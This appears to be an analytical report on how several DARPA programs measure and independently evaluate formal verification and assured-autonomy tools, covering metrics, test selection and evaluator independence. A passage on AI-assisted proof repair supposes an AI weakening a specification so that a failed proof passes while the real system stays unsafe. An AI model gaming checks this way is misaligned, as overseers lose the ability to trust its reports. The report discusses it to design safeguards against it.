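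Drawing the changes at random would prevent anyone from choosing them, but it would not make the test much more informative. The chance that two random changes are both easy is (953/956) × (952/955), or 99.4 percent, and the chance that all eight are easy is about 97.5 percent. A tool that failed ten times as often, on 30 of the 956 changes, would still handle eight random changes without a failure about 77 percent of the time. With so few tests, an evaluator has to include hard changes on purpose, so the result depends on who decides which changes are hard.

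Lines are also an imperfect measure of expert effort. Renaming a variable might alter 500 lines in a minute, while finding a single missing loop invariant can take an expert days. Since DARPA is concerned with experts' time, hours of expert work per change would be a more direct measure, and the instrumented tools could presumably help record them.

The metric must also account for new lines. Galois made two changes to its test system in Phase 1. The first changed how the system checks its software at start-up, switching to a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. This added 486 lines and removed 17. The second gave the engine-protection component a network connection, adding 453 lines and removing 25. These totals include both code and specifications. An edited line counts as one removed and one added, so the first change altered at most 17 existing lines.

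If the metric counts only edits to existing proof lines, that change required almost no maintenance. But Galois notes that it required writing many new contracts. Galois gives the line counts but no maintenance percentage, so it is unclear whether the team counts new contracts as maintenance.

### Who chooses the changes

In PROVERS, the platform teams, which are themselves performers, choose and supply the systems, the properties and the change requests. DARPA told bidders that the changes "are not meant to be 'surprises'" for either the toolmakers or the platform owners, and that the teams need not agree on them in advance with the red team or Sandia. Bidders had to describe the changes in their proposals in enough detail to convince the program manager that they had a strong plan.

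A toolmaker may therefore know the test before building the tool. DARPA also allows the same bidder to win awards for both tools and a platform, and does not regard this as a conflict of interest.

The team led by Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, works this way. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) lists Collins as one of the toolmakers and as responsible for "user feedback and measurement". Collins also provides platforms and the requirements changes used to evaluate the tools. Galois has a similar arrangement. *VERSE* (Banerjee and Pierce, 2024) presents the tool, the system under test and the evaluation as parts of one project.

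DARPA had sensible reasons for this. A company that builds mission computers knows which changes come up, while an outsider might invent unrealistic ones. Engineers in industry usually know what change they are making, so a test of maintenance does not need to surprise them. Some platforms are sensitive, which limits who can work on them. A company is also more likely to adopt the tools if it sees them work on its own product, and adoption was the aim of the program.

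These reasons justify letting the platform owner propose changes, but someone else could make the final selection. Sandia could take a system's real revision history, pick past changes that had caused trouble, and ask the team to repeat them with the new tools. The changes would be realistic because engineers had already made them, and the toolmakers wouldn't know which ones to prepare for. DARPA also kept the option of providing its own test system if the proposals left a need for one.

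A common system would also make the teams easier to compare. DARPA expected to pair each toolmaker with one platform, so a team's higher score may reflect the tool, the platform or the changes. Sandia can follow one team's progress over time but would find it hard to rank the teams.

Two of the components Galois chose, the engine protection and the secure start-up, began as high-assurance software. Galois wanted to show that its new tools could reach similar assurance at lower cost than the original effort. This comparison is more useful than most because its baseline is a real earlier project. But the team converted many existing specifications into CN. Working out what to specify is a large part of the first effort, so some of any saving would come from reusing that work.

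### Experts in Phase 1, ordinary developers in Phase 3

The plan's best feature is its limit on who may carry out the exercises. Experts in formal methods could take part without limit in Phase 1, but in Phase 3 DARPA expects developers without that expertise to do the work. It describes the intended users as having a bachelor's or master's degree and no training in formal methods.

This tests the program's central claim directly. An expert demonstration, even on a difficult task, won't reveal whether a proof tool works only when its inventor uses it. DARPA stated the restriction before choosing the teams, so they had about two and a half years to prepare.

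The test has two weaknesses. By Phase 3, a developer on a platform team may have worked alongside the toolmakers for 30 months, and could know the tool far better than a new user despite having no formal training. The tasks also become more complex over that time, so if scores fall, Sandia may not be able to tell whether the developers or the harder tasks were responsible. Giving the same change to both an expert and a newcomer would separate the effect of the developer from the effect of the task.

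BAE Systems, another performer, won a $6 million PROVERS contract, according to Defence Leaders' *BAE Systems Secures $6M DARPA Contract to Advance PROVERS Program* (2024), and has already published some evidence about ordinary engineers from that work. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of taking existing tools to engineers who maintain safety-critical C++ software.

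The engineers did not want to learn a new language for writing annotations, which are notes in the code that tell the proof tool what should be true at a given point. The tool Frama-Clang needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. Some of these lines served only to establish that the loop ends, which any novice programmer can see.

Even then, the annotations specified only that the result must be greater than zero. The right answer is 45, but a program that returned 1 would have passed. To get this weak guarantee, the engineers added more lines than the code contained. A metric based on lines of proof, or on the number of functions with a proof, would count this as a success.

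The engineers preferred tools that need no annotations, but together those tools produced more than 160,000 detections on the company's code, about 40,000 of them in library code that the team had not written. Li and colleagues then tried several tools on a short decoding program with known bugs. Two found nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three, and the most thorough gave 17 but missed a memory leak that another tool had caught.

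Another problem was that the software's requirements described the whole system, and none translated directly into a contract for an individual function. This may be a bigger obstacle to wider use than the difficulty of proof, since a better prover doesn't help a team that hasn't written down what its functions should do.

The BAE report covers one team's experience and isn't a controlled user study, but it is some of the most useful public evidence from PROVERS, partly because it is so unflattering. It also describes a trial of CN, Galois' language, by people who had not designed it. They found that CN needed fewer annotations than Frama-Clang, but they had to add extra checks against arithmetic overflow.

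### What the teams have reported

Most of the published results come from performers. Neither Sandia nor the red team appears to have published its evaluations.

The Collins team includes Carnegie Mellon University, Kansas State University, the University of Kansas, the University of New South Wales and the companies DornerWorks and Proofcraft. *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) describes the team's two platforms. DornerWorks maintains the open platform, which has unrestricted drone software. The restricted platform is a Collins mission computer for small tube-launched drones. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that it had completed its initial integration of the verified seL4 microkernel.

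Carnegie Mellon University's contribution is Verus, which checks programs in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The university's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes the aim as tools that non-experts can use. In November 2026, the software company AdaCore announced a collaboration with the university's researchers on Verus (Barker, 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust*). The collaboration suggests commercial interest in the tool, but it doesn't show how well ordinary engineers can use it.

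Galois put its test system online with the code, the specifications and instructions for rerunning the proofs. Outsiders can check that the proofs succeed and read the specifications to see what the proofs establish. This partly makes up for Galois having written everything.

Doing the same will be harder in the later phases. DARPA required open systems in Phase 1 but allowed classified ones afterwards, and Galois planned to move to a proprietary system in Phase 2. Outsiders may therefore see most of the evidence from Phase 1, when experts could help, but much less from Phase 3, when the developers have to work alone. DARPA does say public work should continue throughout. Sandia could also publish scores and describe the changes behind them without releasing the systems.

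### When AI does the repairs

DARPA designed the maintenance metric in 2023, when manual proof work was the obvious bottleneck. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the proof work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

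*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications and a mathematical description of how the processor behaves.

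The PROVERS metric would be of little use to a funder assessing such a project. If AI regenerates the proofs after every update, the share of proof lines that need manual change is zero. If an update instead forced people to rewrite all 26,000 trusted lines, the job would be huge and mistakes would be dangerous. Yet those lines equal only 0.4 percent of the 6.5 million lines of proof, which would look like an excellent score. A team using AI therefore needs a separate count of changes to the trusted lines.

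PROVERS teams have moved in the same direction. In 2025, the Collins team was using language models to explain why a contract had failed and to suggest repairs. Hardin points out that a mathematically rigorous checker rejects any mistaken suggestion, which is true if the repair leaves the contract unchanged. The team was also exploring AI help with writing properties and updating models, where a checker offers less protection. For example, if the water-tank proof fails after an update, one way to repair it is to raise the limit in the specification from 100 litres to 110. The checker would accept the new proof even though the tank would overflow.

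By May 2026, Collins Aerospace (2026) was using language models to generate specifications for parsers, the parts of a program that read incoming data. It argues that people can inspect these higher-level documents more easily than code. The documentation for HAMR, a code-generation tool that the Collins team uses, describes early experiments in which AI agents both wrote and verified system specifications with little human help. This could solve BAE's problem, which was that nobody had written specifications for individual functions. It also means that one AI system may both decide what the software should do and prove that the software does it.

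In the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues separated specification from proof. A person guides the agent that writes specifications, and the system accepts a proof only if the proof checker confirms it against the approved specification. An evaluator could apply the same rule to maintenance by freezing the specification before each update and recording each later edit and who approved it.

### The defense department asks for performance indicators

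The Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the defense department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production. In May 2026, Shull, an official in the department's research office, presented a draft in *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026). The draft proposed defining or refining key performance indicators for formal methods across the department.

Shull wants the indicators to set expectations for cost-effectiveness "relative to alternative security approaches". HACMS had no conventional team to compare against, and the PROVERS metrics don't require such a comparison. Shull also plans to use data from DARPA's 2025–2028 pilot projects to learn which metrics are useful across several programs. The department was therefore still deciding what to measure three years after DARPA wrote the PROVERS metrics.

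The presentation reports more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to military programs. It also reports that a 2025 assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but gives no figures for them. It includes a question for the audience about how the government would "monitor progress, and know if the work is successful" when upgrading a system's security.

The proposed answer includes five "ratcheting levels", on which the department also asked for feedback. At the first level, a contractor delivers an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The second adds descriptions of every valid input, and the third adds a certificate of memory safety. The fourth requires models and proofs of stated properties. The fifth requires full specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against a defined threat.

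These levels would be easier to compare than the PROVERS property classes, because every contractor would face the same list and each level is something a contract can require. Most of Galois' contracts would probably count towards the third level, and a smaller number towards the fourth. But all five levels describe what a contractor delivers, and none requires anyone to keep it up to date, so a system could reach the fifth level on delivery and lose its guarantees at the first software update.

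## Assured Autonomy and ANSR: testing safety claims about learned components

HACMS and PROVERS concern code that people wrote, so someone can in principle state what each piece should do. A neural network that spots obstacles in camera images is harder to specify, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a parked truck. DARPA has run two programs on vehicles with such learned components, Assured Autonomy (from 2017) and Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR, announced in 2022). In ANSR, DARPA hired one organisation to attack the other teams' assurance claims, which are statements that a system is safe or correct in some respect, together with the supporting evidence.

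### Assured Autonomy and the cost of testing

Assured Autonomy had three phases, of 18, 15 and 15 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017). Three of its four technical areas developed methods: one for assuring a system during design, one for monitoring it in operation, and one for combining the two into "dynamic assurance", which engineers update as the system changes. The fourth supplied vehicles and challenge problems. No technical area was devoted to independent evaluation.

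DARPA wanted the program to make design-time assurance work on larger systems, reduce the resources that monitoring uses, scale up dynamic assurance, and lower the number of trials needed to reach assurance.

The last goal responds to a statistical problem. One way to argue that a driverless vehicle is safe is to show that it has no more accidents than human drivers. In its launch announcement, which the trade site I-Connect007 carried, DARPA warned that showing this by testing alone would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades.

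The arithmetic is short. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, since a system with any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With this bound, 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, while a claim of one in a million needs about three million clean trials. If each trial were a five-minute flight, three million trials would take one drone more than 28 years of continuous flying. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

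Even these numbers are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. An evaluator learns much less from a thousand flights down the same street on the same afternoon than from a thousand varied ones. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. If engineers retrain a neural network, they have a new system, so strictly they have to restart the count from zero.

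Simulated trials are much cheaper, but DARPA thought they gave very little confidence about events that are rare and serious.

### What a proof adds, and what remains to test

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Suppose a drone must stay out of a restricted zone, and its planner always keeps the drone's estimated position at least 2 metres outside the boundary. Engineers can prove that the drone stays out whenever the estimate is wrong by less than 2 metres. This holds for every route and every shape of zone, which no number of test flights could establish.

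The proof doesn't show how often the estimate is wrong by more than 2 metres. If the estimate comes from a learned component, somebody has to measure that error rate, and showing that it is below one flight in a million still takes three million flights without an error that large.

A monitor can help. Suppose the drone also carries software that looks for bad estimates and lands the drone when it detects one, and the engineers prove that the drone always lands before it can reach the zone. The drone can then enter the zone only if the estimate is bad and the monitor misses it:

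*chance of entry ≤ chance of a bad estimate × chance that the monitor misses a bad estimate*

If each chance on the right is at most one in a thousand, the chance of entry is at most one in a million. To support these two smaller claims, the evaluator needs about 3,000 ordinary flights without a bad estimate and about 3,000 bad estimates, all of which the monitor catches. That makes about 6,000 trials instead of three million, although the combined confidence could be as low as 90 percent because either bound might be wrong.

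Finding 3,000 bad estimates is difficult. If they occur once in a thousand flights, waiting for that many would take three million flights, and the saving would disappear. The evaluator has to cause them deliberately, perhaps by adding fog to the camera images, and the result is only as good as the staged failures' resemblance to real ones. With a proof, the evaluator can therefore spend less time counting crashes and more time looking for conditions in which the estimate is wrong and the monitor fails to detect the error.

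### Who assessed Phase 1 of Assured Autonomy

The developers tested their own tools, together with the organisations that supplied the vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes "evaluation teams" at Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army ground-vehicle center, but these teams led collaborations with the developers. They appear to have worked in the technical area for experimental platforms, in which case DARPA paid the two companies as well as the developers. DARPA mentions no outside group that checked their conclusions.

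Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT on an aircraft that taxis by itself. They tested the tools in a simulator and on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared on the runway, the software detected it and steered around it. When the researchers obscured or added noise to the camera's view, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, worked with the Army center on an off-road vehicle. Using a method similar to the one in the drone example, HRL wrote computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the learned components and added a monitor to measure how far the real vehicle departed from the model. DARPA reports that HRL tested this by using its own tools to find situations where the system might misbehave, confirming in simulation that those situations were unsafe, and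 then driving the real vehicle around obstacles. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the test might have left out situations that HRL's tools overlooked.

Northrop Grumman's partners, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, worked on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. DARPA says the vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for the mission.

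DARPA published almost no numbers for any of this. It didn't report how many runs there were, or how often the aircraft failed to detect an obstacle or stopped for no reason. It also didn't estimate how many trials the new methods saved, so there is no public measure of progress on one of the program's four goals. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, was fairly modest about the results and said that covering more hazards and making the system robust to changes in the environment were left for Phase 2.

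At least one Assured Autonomy contract later grew. HigherGov lists it in Malibu, where HRL has its laboratories, so it is probably HRL's. Its end date moved from May 2022 to September 2024, and its potential value rose from about $10.0 million to $12.6 million. Nothing in the listing connects the extra money to a test result.

### ANSR hires an attacker for assurance claims

By 2022, Assured Autonomy had produced monitors, recovery strategies, a framework for structured safety arguments, and tools for exploring how a vehicle might behave. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the broad agency announcement for the next program, identifies two remaining problems. Engineers could find faults in a learned component but could repair them only by retraining, which might not work. Also, a vehicle that often uses its recovery strategy stays safe but may never finish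 its mission.

DARPA's proposed remedy was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit knowledge such as maps, rules and physical laws. DARPA hoped these hybrids would cope better with new situations and be easier to analyse. Vanderbilt University, one of the performers, acknowledged on its project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, that nobody had yet substantiated the claimed advantages "in convincing, scaled examples".

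DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams. Eight organisations develop the hybrid algorithms, and four of them (SRI International, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace) also develop methods for assuring such algorithms. Systems & Technology Research (STR), a defense contractor, builds the platform and the challenge problems. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is responsible for the fourth technical area, "Assurance Assays and Evaluation".

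APL builds a test harness, software that runs the other teams' systems under controlled conditions and scores them. The harness includes AI methods that search for inputs likely to fool those systems. APL also red-teams the assurance claims, refines the program metrics, and measures how much performance the systems lose when conditions change.

ANSR's assurance teams have to map the conditions in which their analysis shows that a system meets its specification, which DARPA calls "assured regions". Disproving a team's claim requires a failure under those conditions, so it is a different task from breaking into a helicopter, as the HACMS red team did. Suppose a team claims that its drone stays out of restricted zones in daylight when the wind is below 10 metres per second. APL would disprove the claim by getting the drone to enter a zone at noon in a light breeze. Getting it to enter a zone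 at night would not disprove the claim, though the claim may cover too little to be useful.

A team could make its claims almost impossible to refute by claiming very little. DARPA anticipated this and asked teams to make the assured region as large as possible relative to the conditions expected in the mission. So APL has to judge both whether a claim withstands attack and how much of the mission it covers.

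DARPA planned a single evaluation award and accepted no proposal that combined evaluation with another technical area. It pays both APL and the teams that APL tests. Every performer must deliver its source code and document its assumptions and limitations, and every contract includes terms for sharing information between performers, so APL probably has good access. CLARA, DARPA's newer program on high-assurance AI, also keeps the evaluator separate. DARPA (2026) distinguishes the contractors for independent verification and validation from the other performers.

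APL's independence is limited, though, because DARPA asked it both to test the technology and to "demonstrate value" to military missions. The second task gives APL some reason to hope that the technology passes.

People from both sides of the program have also argued together for neuro-symbolic AI. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) was co-written by Alvaro Velasquez, who managed ANSR in 2023; Neema, by then at Vanderbilt; researchers at Carnegie Mellon, another performer; and Gautam Vallabha of APL. They suggest that the approach could make AI systems thousands of times smaller and cheaper, according to Velasquez's current employer, University of Colorado Boulder (2025). An employee of the evaluator therefore publicly favoured the technology while the program was under way. Vallabha may have had no part in the evaluation, however,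 and scientists are entitled to opinions about their field.

### From perfect perception to live flights

ANSR's guiding task is a drone reconnaissance flight over a busy city. A soldier marks an area, and the drone must explore it safely and build a picture of the people, vehicles and threats there without further help. DARPA planned to approach this in stages.

| Phase | Planned length | Task | Basis for evaluation |
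|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Separate parts of the mission, in simulation | Mission performance compared with the state of the art |
| 2 | 15 months | The parts combined into complete missions | Mission measures such as completeness, accuracy and human effort, plus robustness, generalisation and the validity of assurance claims |
| 3 | 15 months | Live missions at military sites | The same kinds of measure, plus after-action reviews and soldiers' feedback |

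In Phase 1, a team working on safe flight could assume perfect perception, while a team working on perception could assume that a human guided the drone safely. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) explains how STR and Microsoft built these assumptions into their simulator. For the flight task, the simulator provides a target's true location as soon as the target is in view of a drone camera. For the perception task, it flies the drone along a precomputed safe path that guarantees a view of the target.

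Splitting the mission like this makes failures easier to trace, but good scores on the parts don't guarantee a good score on the whole. If the flight software gets 80 percent of targets into view and the perception software recognises 80 percent of those in view, the complete system finds only 64 percent, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. It may do worse, because a route the drone chooses for itself could give poorer views than one chosen to guarantee that the targets are visible.

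Assuming perfect perception removes the hardest part of the assurance problem. A proof that the drone flies safely if it perceives everything correctly is useful, but the learned perception component is the part most likely to violate that condition. APL can test the whole safety argument only after DARPA removes the assumption in Phase 2.

For an interim Phase 1 evaluation, STR and Microsoft generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions. They varied the drone's altitude and route as well as snow, fog, wind and camera noise. Light snow, for example, can hide the true colour of a car the drone is looking for. If a system completed 9,000 independent trials without a failure, the 3/*n* rule would support a failure rate below about one in 3,000. But all the variations were set in one simulated suburban neighbourhood, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how the system would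 perform in a dense city.

Performers also used the same toolkit to train and test their systems before the evaluation. Keno and colleagues don't say whether APL kept a held-out test of scenarios that the teams had not seen. The software company Kitware works on AIQ, another DARPA program that seeks mathematical guarantees for AI. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* mentions using generative and adversarial methods to create tests of this kind, with difficult examples from outside the domain of the training data.

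### Two targets that need interpretation

In 2022, DARPA set two overall targets for ANSR: a tenfold improvement over current baselines, and a performance loss of less than 5 percent when the evaluator changes the scenario, such as by altering how people and vehicles move. Under ANSR's version of the continued-funding clause, the metrics "may" serve as the basis for the decision but do not have to.

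The tenfold target can't apply literally to every measure. DARPA projected that the best existing systems would recognise objects with about 60 percent accuracy, and accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. A tenfold cut in the error rate, from 40 percent to 4, might make sense, but someone would have to define the target that way.

The 5 percent target is ambiguous too. If it means a share of the original score, the calculation is

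*loss = (original score − score after the change) ÷ original score*

A system that falls from 90 to 84 loses 6.7 percent and misses the target, while one that is much worse in both conditions, falling from 40 to 39, loses 2.5 percent and meets it. Averaging can also hide complete failures. If 96 of 100 changes have no effect and the other four make the system fail completely, the average loss is 4 percent, which meets the target. Those four changes matter more to a safety claim than the average does, so an evaluator should report them individually.

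### The published results

Few results are public. Keno and colleagues describe the interim evaluation but give no scores, and APL does not appear to have published any by late 2026. DARPA's budgets for ANSR total about $47 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). The budget fell from $19 million in 2025 to $4 million in 2026, which Forecast International attributed to an accounting change and, probably, to the program being nearly complete. Under the schedule in DARPA's announcement, the live phase would end around January 2027.

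The most detailed public results come from a performer, Monash University in Australia. Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tested their system, NEUSIS, in the ANSR simulator. A drone had five minutes to search parts of a 500-by-500-metre neighbourhood for particular cars, such as a red SUV, while avoiding keep-out zones. A car counted as found if the drone reported the car's position to within 5 metres. NEUSIS found 61.8 percent of the targets. A baseline system, built from components that Cai and colleagues say were originally selected for ANSR, found 29.6 percent.

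The comparison is informative because Cai and colleagues also replaced one part at a time. Their planner alone raised the baseline's success rate by about two percentage points, and their perception software alone raised it by about seven. With both, the rate reached 40.3 percent. Adding a "world model", which combines sightings over time and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall, contributed the remaining 21.5 points. This is some evidence for DARPA's idea that explicit knowledge can correct a neural network's mistakes.

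Another of their tests shows that an idealised component does not always give an upper limit on performance. With their planner and "ground truth" perception, which made no mistakes but reported targets only within 25 metres, the success rate was 54.5 percent. With the system's own fallible perception it was 61.8 percent, possibly because the real cameras could recognise cars from farther away.

These results measure capability, not safety. The tables don't show how often the drone entered a keep-out zone or separate clear weather from fog or snow, so they can't establish whether NEUSIS meets the 5 percent target. The drone also started with an accurate map of the walls, trees and roads. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and relied on accurate positional data.

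### Letting the evaluator change the measures

DARPA asked APL to refine the metrics after it had made the awards, partly because it considered measuring trustworthiness a research problem in itself. The Monash results show why metrics can need refining. Cai and colleagues point out that their success rate barely penalises false reports, because a system that reports cars all over the neighbourhood needs only one correct report per target. This helped the baseline reach nearly 30 percent.

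They therefore also give an F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of targets found. On end-of-mission reports, the baseline scores 4.4 out of 100 and NEUSIS scores 52.1.

NEUSIS's success rate is about twice the baseline's, but its F1 score is nearly twelve times the baseline's, so whether it achieved a tenfold improvement depends on which measure is used. F1 is the better measure, so an evaluator would have good reason to switch to it, and the switch would turn a clear miss into a pass. An evaluator who wanted to rescue a struggling program could make the same change and give the same reason.

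Forbidding changes to the measure would leave the program with one that rewards false reports. It would be better to choose the new measure before anyone sees the next results, and to score at least one round of tests by both measures. The evaluator should also reconsider the target separately, because ten times a baseline of 4.4 is only 44. A drone could reach that F1 score while missing many cars or reporting many that aren't there.

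Someone also has to approve each change, and performers may lobby for measures that suit their systems. A reviewer from outside the program would have less reason than the program manager to prefer an easier test. DARPA requires every performer to write a report after each phase, so a record of what APL changed and why may well exist, but neither DARPA nor APL appears to have published one.

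## Intrinsic Cognitive Security: checking the proof, the model and the assumptions separately

The learned components in ANSR are hard to specify, but its evaluators can run them thousands of times in a simulator. DARPA's Intrinsic Cognitive Security program (ICS) seeks proofs about systems that include a person as a component. DARPA announced ICS in October 2023 to find out whether formal methods can protect users of mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world.

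A soldier might use a headset to see in the dark or to share the position of a target. An attacker could interfere with the headset without breaking into any software, for example by scattering so many objects for it to label that the display lags and the wearer feels sick. According to DARPA (2023), program manager Matthew Wilding wanted ways to protect headsets to exist before unprotected ones became widespread.

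DARPA sorts the dangers into five categories. Physiology covers nausea, dizziness and headaches. Perception covers misreading the surroundings, and attention covers distraction at a bad moment. Confidence covers doubts about the displayed information, which may lead users to switch the equipment off. Status covers leaks of data about the wearer, such as location or pupil size.

Some guarantees can be absolute, such as a proof that the headset never sends pupil data to another device. Others have to be probabilistic, because a user may become distracted whatever the headset does. Probabilistic guarantees depend on cognitive models, which are mathematical descriptions of how people perceive, pay attention, remember or decide.

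Teams spend the first 18-month phase mainly on proofs and models, and the second on prototypes that use commercial headsets. DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in July 2024. On that schedule, the second phase began around January 2026 and will end in mid-2027.

### The evaluator and the teams

DARPA assigned the evaluator to re-check each proof with automated reasoning tools. The evaluator also judges whether each model represents real people accurately, by comparing it with the studies it was based on and with new studies, and confirms that each prototype meets the proof's assumptions.

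DARPA pays the evaluator and the builders under separate contracts, and an organisation may hold both kinds only if it uses clearly separate teams. Builders must hand over their code, models, proofs and any data needed to replicate their results, so the evaluator should be able to repeat most of the work.

DARPA planned one evaluation award of $3 million to $5 million and several development awards of $8 million to $10 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems* reports three contracts from the summer of 2024: $8.1 million for SRI International, $7.7 million for STR, which also built ANSR's test platform, and $4.9 million for Apogee Research. The magazine describes all three as developers, but only Apogee's contract falls within the range for the evaluation award, so Apogee is probably the evaluator.

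The program has at least two more development teams. Pennsylvania State University and George Washington University lead one, the $9 million VeriPro project, according to GW Engineering's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* (2024). Collins Aerospace, which also worked on PROVERS and ANSR, leads the other, Iowa State University's *MATRICS*.

### One guarantee and three ways to fail

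DARPA suggests display lag as something a guarantee could cover. The example below uses display lag, but its numbers and failures are invented.

A headset draws labels on objects in view. Its lag is 15 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each label, and the software never draws more than 50 labels. The cognitive model is that in a half-hour session, 2 percent of users feel sick with no lag, and another 0.2 percent feel sick for each millisecond of lag. The team proves that

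*lag ≤ 15 + 0.5 × 50 = 40 milliseconds*

*share of users who feel sick ≤ 0.02 + 0.002 × 40 = 0.10*

so at most 10 percent of users will feel sick, however many objects an attacker scatters.

Suppose the proof is faulty because one step was never finished. The design allows 50 map markers in addition to the 50 labels, and a marker takes as long to draw as a label. The team marked the case where both limits are reached as unfinished and forgot about it. With 100 items on the display, the lag is 65 milliseconds and 15 percent of users feel sick. The evaluator finds the gap by rerunning the proof with a tool that rejects unfinished steps. Tests on volunteers would not have revealed it, because the sickness model is accurate, and measurements of the prototype would not have either, because it draws labels and markers exactly as the design describes.

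Now suppose the proof is complete and the headset works as described, but the sickness figures came from seated students. The evaluator tests 200 people who walk around wearing the headset at a lag of 40 milliseconds, and 50 of them feel sick, so the true rate is probably close to 25 percent. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because the sickness figures are one of its premises.

In the last case, the proof is valid and the model is right about people, but the prototype slows down when it gets hot. Each label then takes 0.8 milliseconds, the lag reaches 55 milliseconds and 13 percent of users feel sick. To catch this, somebody has to run the headset in a hot room and time it.

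A headset could also pass all three checks and still be dangerous. If the software limits the number of labels to prevent nausea, an attacker could put out 50 decoys and leave no label for the enemy position behind them. The guarantee against nausea would still hold, but the soldier could miss the enemy position. DARPA expected guarantees in different categories to be largely unrelated and did not expect teams to connect the models behind them. A team could therefore prevent nausea by making distraction worse, and none of the evaluator's three duties clearly covers that.

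### How faithful are the models of people?

Of the three checks, comparing models with people requires the most judgement. DARPA did not say how faithful a model has to be, but asked bidders for the evaluation contract to propose their own criteria. Brendan David-John, a researcher on SRI's team, told Virginia Tech (2025) that people had hardly ever attempted a formal understanding of human behaviour in this setting "because it's extremely difficult".

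The teams' early publications support this. *Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) reports work that SRI funded from its ICS contract. The researchers pooled four studies in which people wearing headsets searched for gems and then answered questions about other objects they had passed. From 1,152 answers, they built a model that predicts whether someone will remember an object, using memory as a stand-in for attention. They suggest that when the predicted chance of remembering an important object falls, a headset could highlight it or remove clutter around it.

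The model explains about a quarter of the variation in recall. Its strongest predictor is a group of facts about the user, mainly whether they had been alerted to the memory test. But people were alerted in only one of the four studies, which was also the hardest. Dirksen and colleagues acknowledge that this variable mostly identifies which study an answer came from and has no effect within any single study. In the hardest study, people forgot 63 percent of the objects and the model was right 64.8 percent of the time, so always guessing "forgotten" would have been almost as accurate.

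In the third study, the model was right about 93 of 144 answers and had an F1 score of 78.5 out of 100, the best of the three methods compared. If *R* is the number of remembered objects it predicted correctly, then

*F1 = 2R ÷ (2R + number of wrong predictions)*

With 51 wrong predictions, the score is 78.5 only if *R* is 93. So if both scores come from the same set of predictions, the model was correct only about objects that people remembered, but a headset would need to help with the ones they forgot.

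For a probabilistic guarantee, the evaluator also needs to know how the model performs in the worst conditions an attacker could create, not just on average. An attacker will look for the conditions in which the model is most wrong. Dirksen and colleagues point out that an attacker could pick the kinds of object that people tend to forget.

Studies of people can mislead an evaluator too. *CAESAR* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded test of display lag by researchers from several of the VeriPro universities. Eleven pairs of people wore headsets and rescued hostages on five floors of a virtual building, with a different lag on each floor.

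| Floor | Added lag (milliseconds) | Hostages rescued, all teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 | 62 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 |

At face value, the results suggest that lag helps, and participants also reported more engagement when there was lag. Zhu and colleagues suggest that teams adapted by starting rescues earlier, and they doubt that practice alone explains the results. But every team did the floors in the same order, starting with no lag, so the study can't separate the effects of lag and practice. A model fitted to these data might predict that lag is harmless, and a second study with the same fixed order could appear to confirm it. The evaluator therefore has to check how each study was done as well as whether its results match the model.

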